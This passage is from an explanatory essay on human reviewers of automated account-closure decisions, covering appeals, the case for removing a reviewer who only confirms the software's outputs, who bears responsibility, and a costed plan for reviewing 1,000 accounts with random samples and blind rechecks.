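Appeals can fill some of the gap. Suppose again that 8 of the 20 errors would close innocent people's accounts. If half of those people appeal, and Ruth corrects 90% of the wrong closures she sees, she restores between three and four accounts. The other 12 errors leave fraudsters' accounts open, so nobody appeals against them. Appeals also come after the closure has begun to do harm, and they favour people who know they can appeal and have time to do it.

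### Removing the reviewer

If a reviewer adds nothing, the organisation can remove the position and say openly that the decision is automated. Green rejects removing human oversight as a general solution, but would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mainly or entirely by itself when the decision needs little discretion. Decisions about routine spam might qualify, but not decisions about the museum's posters.

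Before removing a reviewer, the organisation should use seeded errors to establish that the reviewer adds nothing, and should find out why. If reviewers fail because a manager gives them seven seconds per case, removing them rewards the organisation for a failure that its own targets caused.

If the platform admits that its decisions are automated, account holders learn that nobody has checked their case, so they know to ask for a person. Managers can't cite Paul's signature as proof that the software is safe, which gives them more reason to test it. The legal safeguards for automated decisions also apply without an argument about whether Paul was meaningfully involved, although the same law may forbid the platform to automate the decision at all. Admitting the automation hurts the platform's reputation, since people in Henning and Langenbach's experiment rated signed notices as fairer than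 automated ones.

How much people lose when a reviewer is removed depends on what replaces him. Paul confirms everything in his queue, but he can still reject a decision, and an account holder who managed to reach him might have persuaded him to open her file. Without him, she needs to be able to appeal to someone who has the authority to restore her account and the time to read her appeal.

Losing Paul's reasons matters less, because he invented them. The platform now has to explain what the software relied on. If it can't, that problem existed before Paul was removed, and removing him only exposed it.

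Responsibility is the most delicate issue. Paul was a convenient person to blame for decisions he never considered. With him gone, the blame should fall on whoever chose the software and set its targets. But if the platform doesn't name that person, managers can say that "the system" closed the account, and nobody is held responsible.

### A plan for 1,000 accounts

The platform could combine several of these remedies. Ruth needs 50 hours to review every account at three minutes each. The following plan takes 25 hours and allows six minutes per account.

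| Work | Accounts | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth reviews the accounts with the least certain recommendations, recording her own judgement first | 100 | 10 |
| Ruth reviews a random sample of the others in the same way | 100 | 10 |
| A colleague rechecks a random selection of Ruth's agreements and overrides without seeing her decisions or the software's | 50 | 5 |

If Ruth's catch rate and false override rate stay the same, about 7 wrong decisions remain before any appeals. Almost all the corrections come from the 100 uncertain accounts. In the random sample, she corrects about one error every two batches and introduces about as many, so the sample is useful for testing whether the software's certainty still predicts its accuracy. Over five batches, the sample should contain about 3 errors, or about 10 if certainty became unrelated to accuracy.

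The plan would fail if Paul took Ruth's place, because he could enter an arbitrary first judgement for each account and then adopt the software's answer. But his colleague's recheck of 50 decisions would probably expose him, since about 4 of his would be wrong, compared with fewer than one of Ruth's. Someone outside the team that chose the software should see these figures, because that team has an interest in overlooking them.

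The other 25 hours allow 100 fifteen-minute conversations with people who are about to lose their accounts or want to appeal. Ruth should hold them herself because, unlike Helen, she can change the result. The platform can no longer claim that a person reviews every account. In its notices for the 800 accounts that Ruth doesn't review, it should state that software made the decision and on what grounds, name the manager responsible and explain how to reach her.
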